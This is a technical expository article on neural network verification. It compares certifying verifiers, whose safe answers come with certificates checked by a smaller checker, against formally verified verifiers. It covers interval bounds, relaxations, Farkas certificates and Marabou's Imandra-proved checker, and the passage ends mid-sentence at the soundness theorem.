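# Certifying verifiers and formally verified verifiers for neural networks

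## Two ways to make a verifier's "safe" answer trustworthy

Neural network verification uses formal methods to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some region. Neural network verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, are large and heavily optimized, and several entered in the field's annual competition have returned wrong answers. Researchers have tried two ways to make the answers trustworthy. A certifying verifier produces a certificate with each "safe" answer, and a much smaller program, the checker, confirms the certificate. A verified verifier comes with a machine-checked proof that its own algorithm or code is correct.

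### The query and its three answers

A feedforward network is a function N that turns a list of n real numbers into a list of m real numbers, one layer at a time. As Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define it, layer i computes

xᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where xᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer before, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector of biases. The part inside the brackets is an affine map. The function σ, the activation, acts on each coordinate separately, and most verification research assumes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation. By the time a verifier sees the network, training has fixed all the weights.

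A property P consists of an input region Φ and an output condition Ψ. The network satisfies the property when

for all x: if Φ(x), then Ψ(N(x)).

The most studied example is local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network classifies as a "9", the region Φ contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small number ε, and Ψ requires the score for "9" to stay above the score for every other digit. Other properties come from engineers. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that take five measurements and choose one of five advisories. Under one of its properties, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing in (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

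A verification query consists of a network and a property, and a verifier can answer it with safe, violated or unknown. Unknown includes runs that hit a time limit. Many verifiers search for a counterexample, an x with Φ(x) true and Ψ(N(x)) false, so they report a violated property as SAT (the search problem is satisfiable) and a safe one as UNSAT.

Anyone can test a "violated" answer by running the counterexample through the network. The organizers of the annual competition, VNN-COMP, do this, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They take only the input that a tool submits, run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (a standard program for running networks), and compare the output with the property. Rounding complicates this check slightly, so if the output breaks the property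 only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not use that counterexample to penalize another tool that answered "safe".

A safe answer comes with no input that can be run through the network to confirm it, and the region contains too many points to test them all. Mathematically there are infinitely many. Even in single precision, which has about a billion values between 0 and 1, five inputs in that range give about 10⁴⁵ combinations. The competition rules reflect this difficulty. When tools disagree, a safe answer stands unless someone produces a valid counterexample. An incorrect result loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but a wrong safe answer carries no penalty if no tool finds a counterexample.

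Certificates for safe answers exist, but complexity theory suggests that some of them probably have to be very long. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for simple networks. A counterexample is quick to check, even if it was hard to find. Nobody knows of equally compact evidence that shows the absence of a counterexample for every safe query. If it existed, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same, and most theorists believe they are different. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which presents work on shrinking these certificates, describes the ones that current tools produce as extremely large.

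### How a verifier gets to "safe"

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest method. It starts from a lower and an upper bound on each input and computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. For an affine layer whose inputs lie between the vectors l and u, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, take the midpoint μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 and compute

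μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For ReLU the rule is to apply the function to both ends, giving max(0, l) and max(0, u), which works because ReLU never decreases. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1. The midpoint is 0.5 and the radius 1.5, so the bounds are −1 and 2, and after the ReLU they are 0 and 2. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. The trouble is that separate intervals keep no record of how neurons move together. If two neurons both equal the same input x, their difference is always 0, yet IBP bounds it by −1 and 1. Gowal and colleagues got around this by putting the bounds into the training objective, and their networks adapted until the bounds were tight. A verifier that receives an ordinary network has no such luxury.

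Linear relaxation keeps some of the lost information by bounding each neuron with linear inequalities in other neurons instead of with two constants. Affine layers need no approximation. Nor does a ReLU whose input z is always non-negative or always non-positive, since it is then simply z or 0. The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, with l < 0 < u. For these, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual replacement for y = ReLU(z):

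αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the true graph of ReLU lies between the two lines. The region between them also includes outputs the real neuron can't produce. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, the relaxation allows y to be as high as 0.5 at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0. The relaxed network allows every behavior of the real one, so if the relaxed network satisfies the property, the real one does too. If the relaxed network breaks the property, the violation may be a false alarm. Every value of the free parameter α in its range gives a true inequality, so a poor search for α loosens the bound without making it false. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, tunes such parameters by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

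Branch-and-bound handles false alarms by splitting the query into cases. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the verifier uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin by which the output meets its condition. If the bound is positive, the condition holds in that case. If it is negative, the verifier gets a candidate counterexample and runs it through the real network. If the counterexample is genuine, the verifier answers "violated". Otherwise it picks a ReLU and splits the case into one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. The neuron is linear in each, so its relaxation error disappears. In their worked example, the original query has a bound of −2.1 and gives a false alarm, and both of its halves also give false alarms. Of the four cases at the next level, two are verified with a bound of 0.4, one remains unresolved at −0.3, and the last, at −1.4, yields a real counterexample.

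A verifier can answer "safe" only after proving every leaf of this tree safe. With K unstable neurons there can be 2ᴷ leaves, so its speed depends on keeping the tree small. Developers put great effort into choosing which neuron to split, tightening bounds after each split, and adding cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxed region without removing any real behavior of the network. A proof or certificate must account for the reasoning behind each of these techniques.

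### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every safe answer it gives is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a slightly narrower definition of completeness, under which a complete verifier answers safe for every property that holds. It gives an example of a verifier that is complete in this sense but unsound, a program that searches for adversarial inputs with a heuristic and answers safe whenever it finds none. The program answers safe for every property that holds, since there are no adversarial inputs to find, but it also answers safe when adversarial inputs exist and the heuristic fails to find them. A program that always answers unknown is sound, because it never answers safe, but it is not complete.

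IBP and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound over ReLU networks is, in theory, both sound and complete. A network has finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has split all of them, each remaining case is a linear problem that a linear programming solver can decide exactly. Zhang and colleagues derive soundness from the conditions that the bounding step is sound and that the leaves of the tree together cover all the cases.

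That argument applies to the algorithm, but the program that implements it can still be wrong. Isac and colleagues name two sources of error, implementation bugs and rounding in the floating-point arithmetic that verifiers need for speed. A missing case in the splitting code, or a bound rounded in the wrong direction, can make the verifier answer "safe" for an unsafe query, with nothing unusual in the output.

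### The two guarantees as formulas

For a verified verifier, the theorem that its authors prove has this form:

for all N, P: if verify(N, P) = safe, then N satisfies P.

For a certifying verifier with a proved checker, the theorem is about the checker, which receives a certificate c as a third input:

for all N, P, c: if check(N, P, c) = accept, then N satisfies P.

Formally verifying a verifier means proving once that the whole algorithm is sound. Every "safe" answer it gives is then true, even for networks trained after the proof was written, with no extra work per query. The proof usually proceeds operation by operation. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, requires a sound bounding rule for each kind of operation, then extends soundness to the full network by induction, following the order in which the network evaluates its nodes.

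The check theorem holds for every certificate c, whatever verifier is used, even if a buggy solver garbled the certificate or an attacker forged it. The verifier can therefore use any heuristic, hardware or arithmetic. For example, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues prove in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that if their checker for Marabou, a widely used verifier, returns UNSAT, the original query has no solution. Proving this is easier than proving the verifier correct because a checker does no searching. For a branch-and-bound run, it can read the recorded splits, confirm that they cover all cases, and redo the arithmetic that rules out a counterexample at each leaf.

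The drawback is that the check theorem applies to a run only if check(N, P, c) = accept. If the verifier answers "safe" but emits no certificate, or emits one that the checker rejects, the theorem does not establish that the network is safe, though it may be. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), which applies checkers to general-purpose logic solvers, states that a "not certified" verdict carries no claim and that a checker that rejects a correct certificate reduces coverage but not soundness.

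Neither theorem guarantees an answer. A verifier that always returned unknown would satisfy the verify theorem, and a checker that rejected everything would satisfy the check theorem. Ruling these out would also require a proof of completeness. For a certifying verifier, this means proving that every safe query has a certificate the checker would accept and that the solver will find one. Philipp explicitly leaves completeness out of the goals, so users have to learn from experiments how often a tool gives a guaranteed answer.

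The two theorems have nearly the same logical strength, although the verify theorem may look stronger. Suppose a program runs an untrusted verifier, passes the certificate to a proved checker, and answers "safe" if the checker accepts and "unknown" if it does not. That combined program satisfies the verify theorem. Conversely, a verified verifier is a checker that ignores its certificate. The two approaches differ in what happens when the search code has a bug. In the combined program, the bug leads to an "unknown" answer or just a slower run. In a verified verifier, the developers would have had to fix the same bug before they could complete the proof.

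All of this assumes a checker that has been proved correct. Many have not been, including Marabou's original checker, which its developers wrote in C++ with floating-point arithmetic. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, sets two conditions for certificates to be worthwhile. The checker should be much simpler than the verifier, and there should be strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. The C++ checker met only the first. Users benefit from having a smaller program to trust and review, but they have no proof that it is correct. Small programs can also have errors. Philipp reports soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim, which checks proofs from SAT solvers.

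### What to compare

Arguments for certificates usually start from the claim that proving a mature verifier correct is out of reach. Isac and colleagues call it "typically infeasible", and Komendantskaya calls it "close to infeasible", as do Desmartin and colleagues. The three papers come from overlapping groups of researchers who build certificate checkers, so their judgments are not independent. The last two base the claim on the size of Marabou, a complex library that runs on several platforms. Smaller verifiers with correctness proofs do exist, so the choice between producing certificates and proving the verifier correct depends on practical considerations, mainly maintenance, speed, coverage of optimizations, and the trusted base.

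Developers of a verified verifier must repair its proof whenever they change the algorithm. Developers of a certifying verifier can rewrite the solver freely, as long as they also update the code that records its reasoning. A verified verifier may also run slowly because its developers chose simple algorithms or exact arithmetic to make the proof manageable. A certifying verifier can search at nearly full speed, but it then has to record, store and check a certificate for each safe answer.

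Coverage of optimizations refers to which solver tricks the guarantee extends to. A tuned α is easy to cover on either route, because it only requires checking that the final value lies between 0 and 1. Cutting planes are harder, because a verified verifier needs a general proof that its method for generating cuts is sound, and a certificate needs a justification for each cut that the checker can verify.

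The trusted base is everything that the answer's correctness depends on and that no proof or check covers, from the proof assistant to the theorem's definition of the network. Most of the theorems define the network as computing with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of the steps can depend on the hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors that stay hidden in the real-number version and become active in a particular deployment environment. Every verifier they tested missed them.

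## One small query answered by both routes

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show both routes at work:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 1.5. For positive x, h₁ equals x and h₂ is 0. For negative x, h₁ is 0 and h₂ equals −x. So the network computes |x|, which never exceeds 1 on this range, and the correct answer is "safe".

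Plain IBP can't reach that answer. Both x and −x range over [−1, 1], so each hidden neuron gets the bounds [0, 1] and their sum gets [0, 2]. Since 2 is above 1.5, the verifier has to return "unknown". An output of 2 would require x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time, but IBP can't rule this out because it bounds each neuron separately.

Splitting the input at x = 0 solves the problem. On [0, 1], −x is never positive, so h₂ is exactly 0, h₁ lies in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], h₁ is 0, h₂ lies in [0, 1], and y again lies in [0, 1]. Both halves pass, so the verifier returns "safe". Splitting at any c from −0.5 to 0.5 also works, because the upper bound on the worse half is 1 + |c|.

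### What the verified verifier needs

Developers of a verified verifier need two theorems for this run, one that the computed bounds contain the true output and one that the two halves cover the region.

*Verified Neural Network Propagation*, part of the LeanCert library for the proof assistant Lean, has a theorem of the first kind for a layer ReLU(Wx + b). If every input lies in its interval and the dimensions match, every output lies in the interval the program computes. Another theorem chains two layers, which is enough for this example. LeanCert also applies a ReLU to the last layer, but this does not affect the result here because y is never negative. LeanCert's *Neural Network Verification Example* proves output bounds in this way for a network of almost the same size, with two inputs instead of one.

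Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, formalize the underlying mathematics in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Let F be the interval version of a function f. F is an interval extension of f if it gives the exact value f(x) on the single-point interval [x, x]. It is inclusion isotonic if F(X) ⊆ F(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y, so shrinking the input interval never produces outputs outside the original output interval. Together, these properties guarantee that F(X) contains f(x) for every x in X, because [x, x] ⊆ X. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) makes this argument on paper for ReLU networks and adds that any combination of inclusion isotonic functions is also inclusion isotonic.

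The covering theorem rules out a different kind of bug. A program that bounded [0, 1] twice and skipped [−1, 0] would compute correct bounds each time but miss half the region. Brucker and Stell define a function that cuts an interval into n equal pieces. For [−1, 1] and n = 2, it returns [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. They prove that each piece starts where the previous one ends, and that the first piece starts at the lower end of the original interval and the last ends at the upper end. They also prove that the union of such a list is the whole original interval.

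The soundness proof then takes a few lines. The covering theorem shows that any x in the region lies in one of the pieces. The interval theorem shows that y lies within the bounds for that piece, and the program has compared the upper bound with 1.5. The proof doesn't depend on why the program split at 0, so if the covering theorem holds for every split point, developers can change the heuristic that picks the point without changing the proof.

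### What the certifying verifier produces

A certifying verifier can run the same search and record evidence for its answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) arranges this evidence as a tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. A certificate for the example has two leaves and one inner node, which splits the query into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.

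The multipliers specify how to add up the linear facts that hold at a leaf. Suppose there were a counterexample with x ≥ 0. It would have to satisfy all five rows of this table:

| Fact | Source | Variables on the left | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 1.5 | the property fails | −y ≤ −1.5 | 1 |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | output layer | y − h₁ − h₂ = 0 | 1 |
| h₁ = x | ReLU with x ≥ 0 | h₁ − x = 0 | 1 |
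| h₂ = 0 | ReLU with −x ≤ 0 | h₂ = 0 | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | input region | x ≤ 1 | 1 |

In the sum of the rows every variable cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −0.5, or equivalently 1.5 ≤ 1. No counterexample can satisfy a false inequality, so this half of the region has none. In the other leaf, the rows h₁ = 0, h₂ = −x and x ≥ −1 replace the last three, and the sum is the same. (Strictly, the property fails only when y > 1.5. Including 1.5 itself does no harm here, because the true maximum is well below it.)

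Such a list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. The multipliers for inequalities must be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, but those for equations can have either sign. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when there are multipliers that produce a contradiction.

Soundness depends only on the easy direction of the lemma, that a false permitted sum of rows rules out a solution. A solution would make every row true, and therefore every permitted sum of rows true. Desmartin and colleagues proved only this direction for their checker. The converse guarantees that every contradictory leaf has a certificate, which is useful to people who build solvers. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, also shows that with d variables, some certificate uses at most d + 1 inequalities.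 The leaf above has four variables, and its certificate uses five rows.

The checker must also confirm that the rows are legitimate, because a certificate with a false row could "prove" anything. In Isac and colleagues' design, which they built into Marabou, the checker first compares the query at the root of the tree with the original. It then moves down the tree, adding the facts that each split introduces, and at each leaf it combines the rows and checks for the contradiction.

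### What the checker rejects

Gokavarapu's procedure rejects a leaf if a multiplier is negative, a variable remains in the sum, or the right-hand side isn't negative. It writes each equation as two inequalities so that the sign rule can apply to every row. If a solver bug changed the multiplier on x ≤ 1 from 1 to 2, the rows would add up to x ≤ 0.5, which isn't a contradiction. The checker would reject the leaf because x remains in the sum.

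The sign rule prevents a less obvious error. If the property is changed to y ≤ 0.5, it becomes false, since x = 1 gives y = 1. With every multiplier equal to 1, the leaf's rows add up to 0 ≤ 0.5, which is true and so proves nothing. Changing every multiplier to −1 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which looks like a contradiction. The checker rejects it because two of the rows are inequalities, which can't take negative multipliers.

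People make these mistakes too. One example in the first version of Gokavarapu's paper concerns whether z₁ + z₂ can reach 7/12 when z₁ ≤ x₁/4, z₂ ≤ x₂/4 and neither x₁ nor x₂ exceeds 1. The paper gives multipliers of 0 for x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 and 1 for the other three rows, and states that the checker accepts them. The checker would reject them, because the terms −x₁/4 − x₂/4 don't cancel. Changing the two zeros to 1/4 repairs the certificate. The sum becomes 0 ≤ −1/12, which is a contradiction, so z₁ + z₂ cannot reach 7/12, as the paper concluded.

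Detecting a missing leaf requires a different check, because if the solver omits the leaf x ≤ 0, the arithmetic in the remaining leaf is still correct. For example, suppose the output is changed to y = h₁ + 2h₂. The property y ≤ 1.5 is now false, since y = 2 at x = −1, but the leaf x ≥ 0 still has a valid certificate, with a multiplier of 2 on the row h₂ = 0.

The checker therefore has to examine the split itself. In Desmartin and colleagues' checker, the data type for certificates gives every inner node exactly two children, so it can't represent a tree with one of them missing. The checker then tests whether the children are the two cases of a single ReLU. It would return false for x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.5, which leave a gap between them. Desmartin and colleagues also proved that any solution of the original query satisfies one of the two cases in a valid split. This lemma serves the same purpose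 as the covering theorem in the verified verifier.

### Replacing the split with a relaxation

A solver that uses linear relaxation doesn't need to split this query at all. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line for a ReLU gives

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. The certificate shrinks to a single leaf with four rows: the two lines, the equation for y, and y ≥ 1.5. All four multipliers are 1, and the sum is again 0 ≤ −0.5.

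The checker needs one new rule to accept this certificate. Isac and colleagues require developers to fix the permitted rules in advance and build them into the checker. Desmartin and colleagues list Marabou's eight rules for ReLU, each of which derives one constant bound from another, so none produces a sloping line. The new rule would accept the row h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for a neuron h = ReLU(z) if the checker has already established l ≤ z ≤ u with l < 0 < u.

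Proving the rule correct takes two cases. If z ≤ 0, then h is 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z ≥ 0, then h is z, and the inequality simplifies to z ≤ u. In this example, l and u come directly from the input region. In a deeper network, the solver also has to justify them. Gokavarapu uses a second kind of certificate for this, whose multipliers make the rows add up to the claimed bound instead of to a contradiction.

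A verified verifier needs the same two-case proof, but its developers also have to extend the code that computes the bounds. Instead of two numbers per neuron, the code must now store linear functions of the input, carry those functions through each layer, choose the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight, and turn the final expression back into a number. The developers have to prove each step sound and then redo the main theorem for the new code. LeanCert has a separate module for the neuron rule alone, *Verified DeepPoly ReLU Relaxation*, which tracks each variable as a linear function of the inputs.

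The certifying solver's developers write similar code, plus code that records the lines and multipliers, but they don't have to prove any of it correct.

### The same query with k inputs

With one input, the relaxation saves a single split, but the saving grows quickly with more inputs. Suppose a network has k inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each with its own pair of hidden neurons, and its output y is the sum of all the |xᵢ|. The property y ≤ k is true but leaves no slack, since y equals k at every corner of the input region.

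An IBP verifier that splits the inputs needs at least 2ᵏ boxes for this. The region has 2ᵏ corners, and the boxes have to cover all of them. Suppose one box contains two corners. They differ in at least one input, so the box spans the whole range from −1 to 1 for that input, and IBP bounds that input's contribution to y by 2. Every other input contributes at least 1 to the bound, because the box contains a corner. The total is at least k + 1, so the box fails. A successful box therefore contains at most one corner. Splitting every input at 0 achieves the minimum, which is 1,024 boxes for k = 10 and more than a million for k = 20.

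A looser property would require fewer boxes, but the number would still grow exponentially with k. If the property were y ≤ 1.5k, a box could leave up to half of the inputs unsplit. The minimum would fall to 32 boxes for k = 10 and 1,024 for k = 20.

The relaxation needs no boxes beyond the original region. Each input gives two inequalities, hᵢ₁ ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2 and hᵢ₂ ≤ (1 − xᵢ)/2, and adding all 2k of them gives y ≤ k. For k = 10, there are 20 inequalities.

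The certificate has to use the exact negation of the property, y > k. The row y ≥ k would not lead to a contradiction, because the corners satisfy it. With y > k, the rows add up to 0 < 0. Desmartin and colleagues proved a version of Farkas' lemma for this case, in which a sum of 0 is enough as long as at least one strict inequality has a positive multiplier.

The gap between 1,024 boxes and one sum comes from the bounding method, not from the choice between certificates and a verified verifier. A certifying verifier limited to interval bounds would have to emit a certificate with at least 1,024 leaves, and the checker would have to visit them all. A verified verifier with a proved relaxation would need only one pass through the network. LeanCert already offers both interval propagation and relaxations of this kind.

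Interval arithmetic also has limits that no implementation can remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove. *TorchLean* compares IBP with linear relaxation inside the same Lean verifier, on 30 queries about handwritten-digit classifiers. IBP proved safety for none of the queries, and linear relaxation proved it for six.

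## Marabou's certificates and the checker proved correct in Imandra

Marabou appears to be the first neural network verifier to produce certificates for its safe answers. Isac and colleagues added this feature in 2022, along with a checker written in C++. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant, and published a proof of the checker's soundness in 2025.

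### What a split and a leaf contain

Marabou encodes a query using two variables for each hidden neuron, b for the ReLU's input and f for its output. The affine layers become linear equations between these variables, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The ReLU constraints, f = ReLU(b), are the only nonlinear part of the encoding.

Marabou first sets the ReLU constraints aside and runs simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems, on the rest. Simplex adds multiples of the equations to one another until it finds either values that satisfy every equation and bound, or a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If it finds such a variable, the case is UNSAT. If it finds values, Marabou checks them against the ReLU constraints and, if they violate any, splits on a ReLU as in branch-and-bound.

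Isac and colleagues illustrate the certificates with a chain of two neurons:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂), y = f₂

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the query is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It can't, because b₁ is at least 1, so b₂ is at most −2 and y is always 0.

The proof tree for this query has two splits and three leaves. At each split, the tree records the facts that each case adds. The active case of a ReLU adds b ≥ 0 and f = b, and the inactive case adds b ≤ 0 and f = 0. At a leaf, Marabou stores one multiplier for each equation. The leaf in which both neurons are active has five equations:

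| Equation | Written as a row | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ = x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | −2 |
| b₂ = −2f₁ | −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0 | 1 |
| y = f₂ | f₂ − y = 0 | 0 |
| f₁ = b₁ | b₁ − f₁ = 0 | −2 |
| f₂ = b₂ | b₂ − f₂ = 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left side is at most −2, which it reaches when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0. It therefore cannot equal 0, so this case contains no counterexample.

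The Farkas certificates in the previous section also had multipliers for the bounds. Marabou leaves these out because the checker can reconstruct them from the sum. The checker uses a variable's upper bound if its coefficient in the sum is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative.

This format also tolerates small rounding errors. Suppose the first multiplier came out as −1.99 instead of −2. The sum would be −1.99x₁ + 1.99x₂ − 0.01b₁ − b₂, with a leftover term in b₁. A checker that required every variable to cancel would reject this sum. Marabou's checker applies the bound b₁ ≥ 0 to the leftover term and gets a maximum of −1.99, which is still negative. Rounding invalidates a leaf's certificate only when the errors exceed the margin of the contradiction.

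Some leaves need no multipliers because the bounds on a single variable already contradict each other. When the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, the split sets f₂ = 0, but f₂ equals y, which must be at least 0.25. For such a leaf, Marabou stores only the variable's name.

### Keeping the multipliers up to date

A simplex run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and each new bound may depend on earlier ones. Storing a proof of every step would take a lot of memory, and many of the steps aren't used to derive the final contradiction.

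Isac and colleagues keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each list gives a derivation of the bound directly from the case's equations and its "ground" bounds, which come from the query or from a split. With n variables and m equations, the lists contain 2nm numbers in total, however many times Marabou tightens a bound.

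To update a list, Marabou scales the multipliers for each bound it used by the coefficients in the equation, then adds the multipliers of the equation itself. In the example, the first equation gives b₁ ≥ 1, with multipliers (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The fourth equation, f₁ = b₁, then gives f₁ ≥ 1, with multipliers (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). From this bound, the second equation, b₂ = −2f₁, gives b₂ ≤ −2. Multiplying the previous list by −2 and adding 1 for the second equation produces (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), which is the list in the table.

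In general, when a variable's bounds contradict each other at a leaf, the leaf's certificate is the list for the upper bound minus the list for the lower bound. Here the lower bound b₂ ≥ 0 comes directly from the split, so its list is all zeros.

Simplex often tightens a bound using an equation built from several others, so Marabou also has to track how that equation was built. The paper does this by giving each original equation an extra variable, with coefficient 1, that appears nowhere else. No matter how simplex later combines the equations, the coefficients of these extra variables show how much of each original equation went into the result.

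When Marabou splits, it makes the new bounds ground bounds and resets their lists to zero. The other lists carry over unchanged, because a split can only tighten the bounds they rely on. For example, suppose a list proves that y is at most the upper bound of x minus the lower bound of z. With x ≤ 4 and z ≥ 1, it proves y ≤ 3. If a split adds x ≤ 2, the same list proves y ≤ 1. When Marabou backs out of a case, it restores the ground bounds from before the split.

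### Bounds learned from a ReLU

Some bounds follow from a ReLU but not from any combination of the equations. If b is at most 5, then f = ReLU(b) is also at most 5, although no linear equation connects b and f until Marabou splits on that neuron. Marabou stores such a bound as a lemma, which contains the new bound, the rule that justifies it, and the multipliers that prove the bound it was derived from. The new bound then counts as a ground bound in that node and all its descendants.

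The 2022 version had five rules, where c is any constant:

- If f ≥ c and c is positive, then b ≥ c.
- If b ≥ c and c is positive, then f ≥ c.
- If f ≤ c, then b ≤ c.
- If b ≤ c and c is zero or negative, then f ≤ 0.
- If b ≤ c and c is positive, then f ≤ c.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the last rule. The network has an output neuron with b₃ = f₂ − f₁, where f₂ is at most 1 and f₁ is at least 0. One multiplier on this equation proves b₃ ≤ 1, and the rule then gives f₃ ≤ 1. The query is whether the output can be between 2 and 3, so the lemma alone rules that out.

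Lemmas shorten the search but also make certificates longer. Desmartin and colleagues found that lemmas accounted for most of the size of Marabou's proofs and most of the work of checking them.

### The 2022 experiment

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, checking four properties on each of 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries. The proof trees for these queries had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected only 77 of them.

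The result looks less complete when counted by query, because a single failed leaf leaves a gap in the whole proof. Every leaf passed in 97 of the 113 queries (86%). Most of the other 16 had only a few failures, but one had many. The researchers suspected that this query had numerical problems of its own, such as equations with very small coefficients.

The solver cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, found all 77 failed leaves UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers had therefore been correct, and only its multipliers were wrong. Solvers like cvc5 do badly on whole networks, but the splits Marabou makes before reaching a leaf remove most of the difficulty.

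A user who relies on this repair has to trust cvc5's result for the leaf, and cvc5 is a much larger program than the checker. Isac and colleagues point out that cvc5 could supply its own proof for the leaf, which would replace the faulty one in the tree.

Recording the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. The experiments ran without some of Marabou's bound-tightening components, which didn't yet support certificates, so the 5.7% probably doesn't include the slowdown from running without them. The paper describes the checking time as shorter than the solving time "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took either one third or two thirds as long as solving.

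A failed leaf isn't always harmless. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present *Picid*, a newer verifier that combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several existing checkers can read. If a leaf's multipliers fail a test, Picid marks the step as a hole, which means another solver still has to prove it. More than 99.9% of Picid's proofs passed their checks. On one query, however, Picid gave an unsound answer that would have looked like the others without certificates. The proof identified the steps where the error could have started.

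### Why the researchers rewrote the checker

Isac and colleagues proposed trusting the C++ checker as it was. It only walks through a tree and adds up equations, and it never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable. But it still uses floating-point numbers, and a checker that accepts any negative sum could accept an invalid certificate because of a rounding error. In double precision, for example, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 comes to about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0.

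Imandra made it possible to avoid the rounding and to prove the checker correct. Developers write Imandra programs in a subset of the language OCaml and prove theorems about those same programs, so they don't need a separate mathematical model that might differ from the code. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length. It can export the finished checker as ordinary OCaml code for a standard compiler.

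Desmartin and colleagues had a working version of the checker in 2023, but had proved only some supporting facts of linear algebra. They compared it with the C++ checker on certificates from five ACAS Xu queries. They tried storing vectors as plain lists and as search trees that hold only the non-zero entries. They also tried a faster mode that accepts the ReLU lemmas without checking them.

| Checker | ReLU lemmas | Seconds per certificate |
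|---|---|---|
| C++ | checked | 2.6 to 15 |
| Imandra, lists | checked | 311 to 2,210 |
| Imandra, lists | accepted unchecked | 58 to 425 |
| Imandra, sparse vectors | checked | 1,639 to 12,276 |
| Imandra, sparse vectors | accepted unchecked | 11 to 50 |

With lists and full checking, the Imandra checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, and its longest run took 37 minutes. Checking the lemmas took about 80% of the Imandra checker's time on all five queries. Sparse vectors were much faster when the checker skipped the lemmas, taking two to three times as long as C++ on four of the five queries. With full checking, sparse vectors were slower than lists on every query, and the slowest run took more than three hours.

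The developers chose lists more for ease of proof than for speed. Imandra already includes proved facts about lists, whereas the developers would have had to prove the basic properties of sparse vectors first. The drawback is that every theorem has to handle the possibility that two lists have different lengths.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem that Desmartin and colleagues proved is about a function called check_tree. Its inputs are the matrix of equations A, the upper and lower bounds u and l, the set C of ReLU constraints, and a proof tree T. The theorem has this form:

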